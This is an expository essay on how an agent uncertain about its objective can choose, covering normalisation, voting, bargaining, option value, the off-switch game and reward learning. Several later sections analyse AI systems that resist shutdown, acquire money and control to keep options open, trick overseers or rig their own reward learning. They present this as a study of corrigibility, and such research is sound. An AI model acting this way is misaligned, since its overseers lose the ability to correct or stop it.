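| Best minus average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Range leaves the agent indifferent between the first three options. Variance favours option 1, because scores of 1, 0, 0, 0 are less spread out than the second candidate's, so the rule magnifies them more. Best-minus-average favours option 2 or 3, because under the second candidate a random option already achieves, on average, half of the best possible score. Choosing well therefore gains less, and the rule magnifies that smaller gain more.

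Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* describes earlier work with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, which in his view found no rule clearly better than the others in every way. He finds the best-minus-average rule the most appealing, since the job of an agent with one objective is to move the outcome from what a random policy would produce to the best one possible. The worst outcome has no similar role, and he suspects that a rule that depends on it would encourage extortion.

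Best-minus-average has a serious fault, however, because it doesn't treat opposites alike. Suppose one candidate scores four options 1, 0, 0, 0 and the other scores them 0, 1, 1, 1, the reverse. The gaps between best and average are 0.75 and 0.25, so the rule gives the second candidate three times the weight of the first. The agent will choose option 1 only if its credence in the first candidate is above 75 per cent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject the rule because they see no case for treating rare, very good options differently from rare, very bad ones.

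Scaling views by their range treats opposites alike, but it ignores everything between the best and the worst. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine Sophie, who gives 99 per cent credence to a utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives the other 1 per cent to a view that divides actions into the permitted and the forbidden. A murderer is at the door, and she can save her family by lying. The second view puts lying at the bottom of its range, so the range rule makes the lie as bad as the worst outcome on the utilitarian view. The rule therefore forbids the lie, and would do so even if her credence in the strict view were a millionth of 1 per cent. Scaling by variance reduces this problem, because a view that puts nearly all options at one of two extremes has a large variance for its range, so the variance rule shrinks it more.

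Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give two more formal arguments for variance, one of which is geometric. We can treat a candidate's scores for n options as the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. A candidate that scores every option equally has no influence on the decision, so the distance from the nearest such point is a natural measure of influence. If we use ordinary straight-line distance, candidates with equal distances also have equal variances. But if we measure distance by the largest difference in any one coordinate, the same argument supports equalising the candidates' ranges instead.

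The other argument is based on how much a candidate gains, by its own standard, when the agent's credence in it rises slightly. Suppose the candidate scores one option higher than another by d. If the agent might hold any mixture of other objectives, the chance that the extra credence changes the choice between these options is proportional to d. When the choice does change, the gain is d, so the expected gain is proportional to d². The average of d² over all pairs of options is twice the variance of the candidate's scores, so equalising variances gives every candidate the same expected benefit from a little more credence. If we counted only the chance of changing the choice, we would equalise the average difference between options instead.

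Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that variance is the best of the statistical rules because it is the only one both arguments support. Their reading of the arguments is fair, but each argument depends on a definition that reasonable people could choose differently. Both also require a way of counting options, which is a weakness.

### How the list of options changes the scale

In the problem with four options, suppose the agent lists option 1 three times, in versions that differ only in ink colour. The two sets of scores become 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. The variance rule now selects option 2 or 3, and the best-minus-average rule selects option 1. Both results are reversed, although the options are substantively the same as before. The range rule still gives a tie.

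Irrelevant information can have a similar effect. An agent expects to face one of two emergencies, each with a probability of one half. One candidate objective concerns only the first emergency and the other only the second. Each emergency has a right response and a wrong one. The two candidates start with equal variance over the agent's possible policies. If the agent will also notice in the second emergency whether a distant star looks red or blue, it has more policies, because it could respond differently to each colour. Many of the new policies get half the cases right, which brings the second candidate's scores closer together. Its standard deviation falls by a factor of √2, so the variance rule raises its weight by 41 per cent. Armstrong considers this a big worry, because an agent could never safely ignore details that don't matter. The range and the best-minus-average difference don't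 change.

| Test | Range | Variance | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats an objective and its opposite alike | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ignores duplicate options | Yes | No | No |
| Ignores irrelevant information | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ignores options that the agent wouldn't choose | No | No | No |

Range passes most of these tests, which surprised Armstrong, who calls it the dumbest of the rules. However, according to a comment under *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an agent often can't go through all its possible actions, and variance is probably the easiest measure to estimate from a sample. A sample is likely to miss the best and worst options, which determine the range.

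None of the rules passes the last test. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) gives an example of how this can matter. Abdullah has one grant to award and is unsure whether animals count morally. The four applications have the following scores.

| Application | If all sentient animals count | If only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
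| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease of humans and animals | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that harms many rats | −50 | 0 |

With equal credences and only the first three applications, all three rules favour eradicating the disease. Abdullah would never fund the migraine research, because it is worse than eradicating the disease on both views. Yet when he includes it, range and variance both favour the cash transfers. Including it greatly widens the spread of scores on the view that animals count, so both rules shrink the differences between the other applications on that view. Best-minus-average still favours eradicating the disease in this example, but with other numbers, adding such an option can change its choice too. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring spread only among options on the Pareto frontier, which would exclude the migraine research.

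A more basic decision is whether to set the scale afresh for each choice. If the agent does, its preferences can form a cycle. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give an example with three options and three candidates. The first candidate, with credence 0.4, ranks the options C, B, A from best to worst. The second, with credence 0.3, ranks them A, C, B, and the third, also with credence 0.3, ranks them B, A, C. When only two options are available, every statistical rule makes the difference between those options the same size for every candidate, so the agent prefers the option favoured by candidates with more total credence. It therefore prefers B to A by 0.7 to 0.3, C to B by 0.7 to 0.3, and A to C by 0.6 to 0.4.

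Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that variance normalisation and several other rules that avoid comparing theories can recommend a series of choices that is worse by every theory the agent takes seriously. This can happen when the agent rescales separately for each choice. Suppose three candidates are equally likely and the agent receives three offers. Each offer is worth 1 by two candidates and −10 by the third, and the candidate that loses is different each time. The agent accepts every offer, because two-thirds of its credence favours accepting and rescaling gives the loss of 10 the same weight as a gain of 1. After the third offer, the agent is 8 worse off by all three candidates.

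Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore prefer to set the scale once, over all the decisions the agent might ever face, weighted by how likely each seemed before the agent had any evidence. This removes the circular preferences and lets some decisions have higher stakes for one candidate than for another. But the agent would need to know roughly where an option falls among all possible options, and it rarely does. They accept this because they are only describing what makes a choice correct, but somebody building an agent also needs a procedure for making the choice.

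### Uncertainty about how fast returns diminish

An agent may know exactly which good it wants and still be unsure how quickly more of it adds less value. Suppose it gives 1 per cent credence to the view that n units are worth n, and 99 per cent to the view that they are worth √n. The weighted sum is

0.01n + 0.99√n

At 100 units, the linear term is 1 and the square-root term is 9.9. The two are equal at 9,801 units, where √n is 99, and at a million units the linear term is about ten times as large. Above about 2,450 units, the linear term already contributes most of the value of each additional unit.

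The agent's choices therefore depend on the scale of the amounts. Offered either 100 units for certain or an even chance of 300 or nothing, it takes the 100, because the weighted sum is 10.9 for the certain amount and 10.1 for the gamble. When the amounts are a million and three million, it takes the gamble, because the weighted sum is about 11,000 for the certain amount and 15,900 for the gamble. Both gambles are worse than the certain amounts according to the candidate with 99 per cent of the credence. A small credence in linear value can thus make an agent with large resources act almost as if it were certain that value is linear.

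This conclusion depends on the choice of a unit of value, as in the two-envelope problem. Writing the candidates as n and √n assumes that one unit has the same value under both. If instead a million units have the same value under both, the linear term exceeds the square-root term only above 9.8 billion units, and the agent turns down the gamble on three million. Normalising by range gives the largest amount the agent could obtain the same value under both, so the linear term is never more than 1 per cent of the total. But the agent's attitude to a gamble on a million units then depends on whether it could have obtained a billion.

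Another proposal, from a commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, is to scale the candidate objectives so that an extra dollar is worth the same by each. The commenter soon noticed that this goes wrong if one candidate's value is the logarithm of the money spent on it. When the agent spends less on that candidate, an extra dollar becomes worth more by its scores, so the rule scales those scores down. The agent then spends even less, and so on until it spends nothing. The commenter still thought the rule could be sensible for an agent learning what people value, but not for one permanently uncertain about its own objective.

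### Voting

If no common scale exists, an agent can try to do without one. Ecoffet and Lehman tested a method called Nash voting, in which a separate learning program votes on behalf of each candidate objective. Each program gets the same number of votes for a whole episode and can cast them for or against any action. The agent multiplies each program's votes by its credence in that program's objective, then takes the action with the highest total. Rescaling an objective's scores makes no difference because it doesn't give the program more votes.

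In the trolley problem with one decision, the candidate with more credence always won, however many people were on the track. Saving votes had no benefit, so both programs cast all of theirs for their preferred action. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row and didn't know how many people the second would involve, the programs saved some votes if the first had low stakes. Voting can therefore take account of stakes, but only by comparing decisions that share the same budget of votes.

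Under Nash voting, the agent also passed over compromises. In a second test, it could do nothing, divert the trolley towards two people, or stop it by pushing a large man onto the track. The utilitarian scores for these options were −X, −2 and −1, and the deontological scores were 0, −1 and −4. Diverting the trolley is a reasonable compromise when X is large, but apart from small irregularities the agent never chose it, because the objective with slightly more credence could always get its first choice. The agent sometimes compromised when each program was trained without information about which objective it would be voting against.

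Ecoffet and Lehman compared Nash voting with "variance voting", in which each action's votes are its scores after variance normalisation. Variance voting is a weighted sum whose weights depend on the spread of each candidate's scores, and it handled both stakes and compromises well. It failed when they added a button that would harm a great many people, with a score of −300 under the utilitarian candidate and −10 under the deontological one. The agent never pressed the button, but it now did nothing in many situations where it had previously diverted the trolley. This happened because the button increased the spread of the utilitarian scores more than that of the deontological scores, which reduced the utilitarian scores' weight in other decisions. The button did not affect Nash voting.

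Each version was trained only once, in tiny grid worlds with two candidates at a time, and Nash voting often failed to settle into a stable pattern. The experiments therefore show that these faults can occur, but not how often they would in a realistic setting.

The details of a voting rule can matter as much as the choice to vote. Suppose the agent gives each candidate a voting budget equal to its credence in that candidate, instead of multiplying the candidate's votes by that credence, and casting n votes uses n² of the budget. A candidate with a credence of 0.4 can then cast √0.4 = 0.63 votes and loses to one with a credence of 0.6, which can cast 0.77. But if the agent divides the first candidate into two variants that each have a credence of 0.2 and vote the same way, they cast 0.89 votes together and win. Multiplying votes by credences prevents such a division from changing the result.

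Drawing a candidate at random and following it also needs no common scale, but it never leads to a compromise. It is dangerous if the agent draws again for each decision, because a candidate with a credence of 0.1 per cent that favours some disastrous action has a 63 per cent chance of being drawn at least once in a thousand decisions.

A series of decisions creates a further problem, because how strongly a candidate favours an action depends on what the agent will do afterwards. In one of the grid worlds, the agent has to lie to a guard before it can push the man. With an ordinary learning method, the utilitarian scores for lying were calculated as if the push would follow. The agent often lied and then didn't push, because the deontological candidate outweighed the utilitarian one in the second decision. The result was worse than doing nothing by the deontological standard and no better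 by the utilitarian one. Basing each candidate's scores on what the agent would actually do next solved the problem.

### Bargaining

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat the candidates as if they were parties to a negotiation. They use the product rule from Nash's bargaining theory, with credences as exponents. If a candidate with credence pᵢ gives the outcome a score of uᵢ, and gives a failure to agree a score of dᵢ, the agent maximises

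(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × …

As with the town's budget, the units don't affect the choice. For the robot with a credence of 0.51 in the left-hand square and linear rewards, if both disagreement scores are 0, the best division of 100 turns under bargaining is 51 to the left and 49 to the right. A weighted sum would send it left for all 100. Bargaining therefore produces a compromise even when the candidates have no diminishing returns.

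Many people want this kind of compromise when they give to charity. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a donor who is unsure how to compare reducing poverty with improving animal welfare and is strongly inclined to fund both. But the product rule doesn't support the donor's reasons for splitting the money. Because it uses expected scores, it rates giving 51 per cent of the money to one cause the same as giving that cause a 51 per cent chance of receiving everything. A donor who wants to split the money to be safe is unlikely to find the lottery just as good.

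The negotiation is only a metaphor, so no fact determines what would happen if it failed. For the result of failure, the agent could use the worst outcome for each candidate, the result of following a candidate drawn at random, or the result of doing nothing. In Abdullah's case, if we use the worst score on each view among options on the Pareto frontier, the scores for disagreement are 10 and 0, and the rule selects eradicating the disease. If we also include the migraine research, they become −50 and 0, and the rule selects the cash transfers.

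The disagreement point also affects how much influence the rule gives to unlikely candidates with enormous stakes. Their influence is usually in line with their credence. But the rule can select everything favoured by a candidate with a credence of 1 per cent if disagreement would be bad enough by the other candidate's standard, because the loss from accepting that outcome is then small by that standard compared with the loss from disagreement.

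Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find a more serious problem when an agent has several decisions to make. Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to homeless people or to preventing human extinction. She considers two moral theories equally likely. The choice about money matters more under one, and the choice about killing matters more under the other. If she lets the two die and gives to preventing extinction, the result scores 9 under both theories, close to the maximum of 10. The product rule selects this if she treats the choices as one decision. If she treats them separately, the rule selects a coin toss for each, which has an expected score of 0 under both theories. The weighted sum doesn't have this problem, as long as the candidates score the decisions independently. No agent can treat its whole life as one decision, so an agent that uses bargaining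 loses a consistency it needs in practice.

In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that the weighted sum with a statistical scale was better than bargaining. The published version of their paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), leaves the question open. Lloyd has proposed a related approach based on property rights, in which the theories can trade and make contracts.

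### Leaving some options unranked

An agent can also accept that some options cannot be ranked against each other. In a partial ordering, one option can be better than another, worse, equally good or incomparable. For example, the official could count one plan as better than another only if it scores higher on both Ada's function and Ben's. This requires neither a common scale nor a credence.

Eckersley argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should have objectives that are uncertain in some way like this. He starts from proofs in population ethics that no complete ranking can satisfy several attractive principles together. In a simplified version, world A contains a billion very happy people. World B contains the same people, slightly happier, and a vast number of others whose lives are barely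 worth living. World C has as many people as B and slightly higher average happiness, but the happiness is shared equally, so every life is barely worth living. Many people judge that B is at least as good as A, that C is better than B, and that A is better than C, which is circular.

A partial ordering can avoid the contradiction only if it leaves at least two pairs unranked. If the agent accepts that B is at least as good as A and that C is better than B, then C must be better than A, so the agent can't leave just A and C unranked. Eckersley proves that the agent must give up at least two of the principles in such a circle.

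He also considers an agent that assigns each comparison a probability, such as 70 per cent that B is better than A. In any complete ranking, at least one judgement in the circle must be false. The judgements' probabilities of being false therefore add up to at least 1, so in a circle of three, at least one judgement has a probability of 1/3 or more of being false. In a circle of n + 1 judgements, that lower bound is 1/(n + 1). These probabilities are easier to act on than a partial ordering, but they don't measure how much better one option is than another, so an agent can't use them to take account of stakes.

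An agent that can't compare its options still needs a way to decide what to do. Eckersley lists several possibilities, including doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random, looking for a clearly better option and doing research to settle the matter. He concedes that none is ideal. For instance, the agent may be unable to rank doing nothing against the other options.

Treating every incomparable option as acceptable can also lead to avoidable losses. Suppose the official starts with the plan (60, 30), which Ada scores at 87 and Ben at 84. The official may switch to (30, 60), with scores of 84 and 87, because neither plan is better by both functions. The official may then switch to (58, 30), with scores of 85 and 82.2, for the same reason. Each step is permitted, but Ada and Ben both score the final plan below the original. To prevent this, the official would have to remember the original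 plan and refuse any option that is worse by both functions.

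## When the agent can find out what it wants

If the official thinks Ada's and Ben's weights are equally likely to be right, any plan that spends the town's full budget has an expected regret of 5. Learning which weights are right before spending anything would avoid that regret, so the answer is worth up to 5 points. The answer is worth nothing once the money has been spent on parks. An agent that expects to learn about its objective should therefore look for evidence and avoid actions that would leave it unable to use what it finds.

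The agent usually can't finish learning what it wants before it starts to act. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of a household robot that has to learn how its owners want the walls painted before it will bake a cake, which nobody would be happy with. The agent has to balance the reward it can get now, what it can learn about its objective, and its option value, meaning its ability to pursue the right objective once it knows more.

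### What to ask, and about which candidates

In another of their examples, an assistant has to book a flight for Alice. She says she wants the shortest flight, but she has usually chosen cheaper ones. The assistant derives one candidate objective from her statement, which weights time nine times as heavily as cost, and another from her past choices, which reverses those weights. The four available flights score as follows.

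| Flight | Time matters more | Cost matters more | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | −18 | −50 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | −35 |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −40 |
| $9, 1 hour | −18 | −82 | −50 |

With equal credences and no chance to ask, the assistant should book the $2 flight. If it can ask first, it scores −18 whichever answer Alice gives, so the question is worth 17 points. But this assumes one of the two candidates is exactly right. If an hour is really worth $2 to Alice, her best choice is the $6 flight, which doesn't come first under either candidate or their average. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore want the assistant to give some credence to all the weights in between, so that it asks Alice how she trades money against time, not just which extreme she prefers.

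The textbook method for combining sources can work badly when they disagree. It multiplies the probabilities that the sources give to each candidate goal and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. Her words give a 99 per cent probability to toast, 0.99 per cent to soup and 0.01 per cent to cake, and her past choices give the same numbers with toast and cake swapped. The method then gives soup a probability of about a third, though each source gave it less than 1 per cent. At least one source must rest on a bad assumption, such as that Alice always means what she says. Krasheninnikov and colleagues would rather the agent spread its credence over a wide range of candidates when its sources conflict.

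The more candidate objectives the agent takes seriously, the less it can do without asking. One suggestion is that where both sources favour the same behaviour, such as using soap to wash the dishes, most of the candidates should favour it too, so the agent needn't ask. This fails if both sources contain the same mistake.

### Keeping options open

Suppose that the official has an empty plot of land and ten years to use it. A park there would be worth 1 a year if parks are what matters and nothing otherwise, and a library would be worth 1 a year if libraries are what matters. Neither can be undone. A meadow is worth 0.2 a year in either case and leaves both choices open. With a credence of 0.51 in parks, building a park now is worth 5.1 in expectation. If the official will learn the answer after t years, keeping the meadow until then is worth

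0.2t + (10 − t) = 10 − 0.8t

Waiting is better if the answer will arrive within about six years. At a credence of 0.9 in parks, waiting is better only if the answer will arrive within 15 months. If the official could turn a park into a library at no cost, there would be no reason to wait.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, prove a general version of this. In their model, a person reveals the true reward function to the agent at a random time. Until then, the agent does best by maximising the sum of two quantities. The first is the reward it collects while it waits, averaged over the candidate objectives. The second is its ability to pursue the right objective once it learns which one that is. They measure this ability by taking the most the agent could achieve under each candidate from the state it has reached and averaging the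 results. Cooks in a restaurant are in this position before customers arrive. They don't know what people will order, so they prepare to cook many different dishes.

If the answer has the same probability p of arriving at every step, the rule becomes simpler. The agent can treat each state as if it were worth

(1 − p) × average reward there + p × average of the best total achievable from there

and discount later rewards somewhat more heavily than before. When p is close to 0, the agent is back to maximising a fixed mixture, as it would with no prospect of learning. A larger p gives more weight to keeping options open.

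Turner and colleagues tested an agent that loses points for any change in how well it could pursue 20 randomly chosen objectives. In one small grid world, an agent taking the shortest route to the goal pushes a crate into a corner, where it stays permanently. The researchers scored the agent as if it learned its true objective halfway through. It did better than an ordinary agent on 78 per cent of 1,000 random true objectives. In a second world, where the danger was bumping into a pedestrian, it did better only 49 per cent of the time, though its average score was slightly higher. The researchers don't know why the results differ between the two worlds.

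They also warn that maximising retained ability may be a bad idea when the agent shares its world with people. Money, territory and control over others are useful for nearly every objective, so an agent can always keep more options open by acquiring more of them. It may also prevent people from correcting it, or wander too far away for them to reach it. The theorem doesn't cover this danger, because it assumes that the agent's actions don't affect when the answer arrives.

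### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent whose source of information is a person who can switch it off. The agent has an action in mind and three choices. It can take the action without consulting the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the agent off. The agent wants whatever the person wants, but only the person knows what the action is worth to her.

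Suppose the agent thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2. If the agent defers to a person who always decides correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a person is never worse than acting at once or switching itself off, and is strictly better whenever the agent is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

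The agent benefits because her decision depends on the action's value. If lightning stopped the agent half the time regardless of that value, waiting to see whether it struck would be worth only half of 2.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because the benefit of deferring shrinks as the agent becomes more confident. When the agent is 99 per cent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 points and deferring is worth 9.9. If waiting for an answer reduces the payoff by 0.2 points, the agent will no longer defer. Deferring gains 10 points whenever the action would have done harm, so with that reduction the agent stops deferring once its confidence passes 98 per cent.

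The person may also make mistakes. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow for this without assuming any particular form for the agent's beliefs. Deferring is then worth the average gain from good actions times the chance that the action is good and she allows it, minus the average loss from bad actions times the chance that it is bad and she allows it anyway. (This is the formula in their proof. The theorem as printed has the wrong probability in its last term.)

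| Chance that the action is good | Act at once | Defer, person always right | Defer, person right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, the agent should defer only if the person is more likely than the agent to judge the action correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

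Deferring can become the better choice again when a bad action would do much more harm than a good one would do good. If a bad action loses 1,000 instead of 10, and a good one still gains 10, then an agent that is 99 per cent confident can expect −0.1 from acting at once and 7.9 from deferring to the person who is right 90 per cent of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that making an agent less confident than the evidence warrants, in order to keep it deferential, makes it less useful. In their simulations, the agent produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and the loss from excess uncertainty grew with the number of actions it could choose from. They also note that their model is limited because the agent can learn about the objective only from the person's decision. An agent with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn what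 it needed to know and then decide for itself.

### Fully updated deference

*Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the reference site Arbital, turns this limit into an objection to the whole approach. In its example, an AI system gives equal credence to three objectives and starts to pursue the first. When it sees its programmers moving towards the off switch, it takes this as evidence that the first objective is wrong, which leaves the other two equally likely.

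Suppose the AI can score 100 on whichever objective it pursues but achieves nothing on the others. People know the right objective but are less capable, so they would score 60 on it if the AI shut down. The AI's options are then worth the following.

| Option | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Continue with the first objective | 0 |
| Switch to the second or the third | 50 |
| Divide its resources between the second and third | 50 |
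| Shut down and leave things to people | 60 |
| Avoid shutdown, study people until it is 90% sure, then act | 90 |

Shutting down is the best of the first four options, so uncertainty seems to have made the AI willing to let people stop it. The last option, learning first and acting later, removes that willingness because it is better than shutting down. The AI needs what people know, but it can learn this without obeying them. It can also work out in advance that the last option is better, so it has no reason to cooperate in the meantime.

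The AI's decision also depends on the shape of the frontier. If value were proportional to the square root of resources, splitting them between the two remaining objectives would score 71, and the AI would refuse to shut down even if it could learn nothing more.

One attempted repair is to give the AI beliefs under which it can't learn the right objective by watching people. These beliefs would also remove its reason to shut down, because it has that reason only if it expects people to pursue the right objective afterwards. If it expects that, what people do is evidence about which objective is right.

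In a comment on michaelcohen's *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah says he doesn't find the problem very compelling. If the AI considered the right objective from the start and interpreted the evidence correctly, it would end up pursuing what people want. It would prevent them from switching it off, but he thinks that would be fine. He calls such a system "aligned but not corrigible", where corrigible means that it lets people correct it. His doubts are about the two conditions, because it seems hard to guarantee that the candidate objectives include the right one, and also hard to specify how human behaviour counts as evidence for one candidate over another.

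Arbital largely accepts the first part of this. If designers knew how to make an AI that would reliably learn the right objective, they could leave it to do its work. The disagreement is therefore about an AI that will learn the wrong objective. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is uncertain only about the colour. When people try to shut it down, it asks them for the colour, they say red, and it carries on making red paperclips. Being uncertain and learning from people didn't help, because every objective it considered was bad.

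The same essay reports a debate between Stuart Russell, one of the creators of the off-switch game, and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Russell argued that getting an AI to search for human values is real progress, even if somebody still has to write the rules for the search. He compared it to writing an algorithm for square roots instead of guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves, but said that if the rule leads the AI to the wrong objective, the AI will pursue that objective and won't let anyone shut it down. Russell also argued that the AI would eventually let people switch it off, since it would start with weak beliefs about what they want and converge gradually.

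The objection succeeds against the claim that uncertainty alone keeps a capable AI under control. But whether such an AI would resist depends on the numbers in the table. It would shut down if studying people could make it only 55 per cent sure, or if it would lose more than 30 points by resisting them. The objection also doesn't show that the result of resisting would be bad. Astral Codex Ten claims that the same considerations apply to an AI whose objective differs from the human one by 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent. That may be true of the AI's reasons for refusing to shut down, but an objective that is only slightly wrong on every feasible outcome can cause only a small loss. Arbital allows that a minor difference may not lead to a conflict, for example if the AI would lose more from a fight than it could gain.

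### When the agent can influence the answer

So far the agent's actions have affected what it knows about its objective but not which objective is right. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines the case where the agent's actions affect both.

A child is choosing between two careers and can ask one parent, whose recommendation will become the child's objective. Becoming a banker is easy and scores 10 by the banker's objective, while becoming a doctor is hard and scores only 1 by the doctor's objective. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing the objective, and the child learns nothing from the answer. Asking the mother leads to the higher score.

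To exclude this, Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions. A learning process is unriggable if how the agent acts doesn't affect its expected objective, which is the average of the candidate objectives weighted by the probability that the agent will end up with each. A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the world determine which objective is right, or at least how probable each is, and the agent's actions only provide evidence about those facts. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the agent can still influence some unriggable processes. Which kind of process the child faces depends on what it believes about the parents.

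| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Kind of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

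In the second case, the child can't expect to gain by asking one parent instead of the other. But in a world where the parents disagree, the right career depends on which parent the child asks, so no fact about that world determines it.

In another example, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss decides whether it plays white or black. Normally it wants its own side to win, but before the toss it can choose to want the other side to win instead. Either way, it has an even chance of ending up wanting white to win, so the process is unriggable. Yet the agent will choose the reversal, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

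A riggable process can even lead an agent to choose a policy that is worse than another by every candidate objective. Suppose the parents are certain to disagree, and asking the mother loses 1 point by both objectives. The child still asks her, since 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available from asking the father. Asking the father and then doing the same things would score 1 point more by both objectives. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent that maximises its expected score under an unriggable process never chooses a policy when another would certainly have been better by every candidate objective. For any riggable process, some relabelling of the candidates leads the agent to do so.

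They also trained simple agents on a small grid with money on one side, a stethoscope on the other and a parent at each end. Each step reduced the score by 0.1. When both parents were sure to say "doctor", the agent avoided them. An answer would have committed it to the doctor's objective, under which it could score at most 0.9 after one step. Without an answer, it still gave the banker's objective half the weight, so it went straight for the money, with an expected score of 4.9. By the doctor's objective, it scored −0.1. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, suggests picturing such an agent as a series of agents that each determine the values of the next, so that the earlier ones have a stake in what the later ones will want.

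Armstrong and colleagues propose a repair that works for any learning process. The agent estimates the answer it would have got if it had followed some fixed default policy, and adopts that instead of the answer it actually gets. They compare this to telling an agent to maximise the objective that people would have written in an envelope if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but that gives it no information about what people would have written.

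On the grid, the default was to ask the mother, so her answer was correct by definition. When each parent was equally likely to give either answer, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was nearer. It expected an average score of 5.2 but got 2.45 when scored by the mother's answer, because the parents disagreed half the time. The repaired agent walked further to ask the mother and averaged 5.0.

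The repair requires designers to choose the default policy in advance, and that choice partly determines what counts as the right objective. They also have to define asking a parent, or writing in an envelope, precisely enough that a capable agent can't satisfy the definition in some unintended way. Armstrong and colleagues argue that a learning process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. Designers may therefore have to choose between an agent that can't rig its own learning and one that people can keep correcting.

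The same distinction matters in the off-switch game. If the person's decision is evidence about what she wants, the agent gains nothing by tricking her into allowing a harmful action, but it has a reason to trick her if her permission itself makes the action good by the agent's standard.

### Stopping too soon

michaelcohen argues that when an agent is unsure of its objective, its caution comes from expecting to learn more. He argues that uncertainty alone doesn't moderate an agent, though people often expect it to. He proposes measuring the agent's expectation of learning by the expected KL divergence between its later beliefs and its present ones, which he calls the expected information gain.

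An agent can stop learning before it has learned enough. Suppose an agent knows that an evening at home is worth 0.6 to it. It thinks an evening at the opera is equally likely to be worth 1 or nothing, and each visit leaves an impression that is right 80 per cent of the time. After two bad impressions, its credence that it values opera is 1 in 17. Depending on how patient it is, the agent may reasonably decide that another visit isn't worth giving up an evening at home. It then stays at home, where it gets no more evidence about opera.

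If the agent gives up as soon as it has had two more bad impressions than good ones, there is a 1 in 16 chance that it will abandon opera even though opera is worth 1. If it gives up at the first bad impression, the chance is at least 1 in 5. Its reasoning is correct in both cases. A more patient agent would tolerate more bad evenings before giving up and so run a smaller risk, but the risk stays above zero for any finite number of bad evenings.

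michaelcohen cites a theorem that the information an agent expects to gain from its own behaviour falls to zero, and at first said that this happens pretty fast. Shah pointed out that the theorem describes only what happens in the limit. michaelcohen agreed that it doesn't establish the speed, though he believed that a separate argument would. If he is right, a designer needs some assurance that the agent will understand its objective fairly well by the time it stops learning. Shah thinks it would be too strict to demand that the agent always finds the best policy. A household robot needn't discover the ideal cleaning schedule, as long as it cleans fairly regularly. That is reasonable when the agent's remaining errors are cheap, but an early mistake about something more important could become permanent in the same way.

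### Treating one's own choices as evidence

An agent that doesn't know its own objective and has nobody to ask might try to learn it by watching what it does, but this method can fail completely. Economists use the same method to infer people's preferences from their choices, and even then the evidence can be ambiguous. In an Astral Codex Ten essay, the writer, who had spent the day writing and rewriting it, wonders whether this reveals a preference for writing and deleting articles while frowning at the keyboard.

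Imagine an official who thinks they are equally likely to value parks or libraries, so they toss a coin and build a park. They then reason that somebody who really valued parks would choose a park 80 per cent of the time, and somebody who valued libraries would do so only 20 per cent of the time, so they raise their credence that they value parks to 80 per cent. This leads them to build another park, which raises it to 94 per cent. After five parks it is above 99.9 per cent. If the coin had landed the other way, they would be just as sure that they valued libraries.

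The mistake is in the 80 and 20 per cent figures. They would suit somebody whose choices came from their true objective, but the official's first choice came from a coin and the later ones from the official's own credences. Whichever objective was right, the first choice had a 50 per cent chance of being a park and the later ones were certain to be parks, so the correct credence after five parks is still one half.

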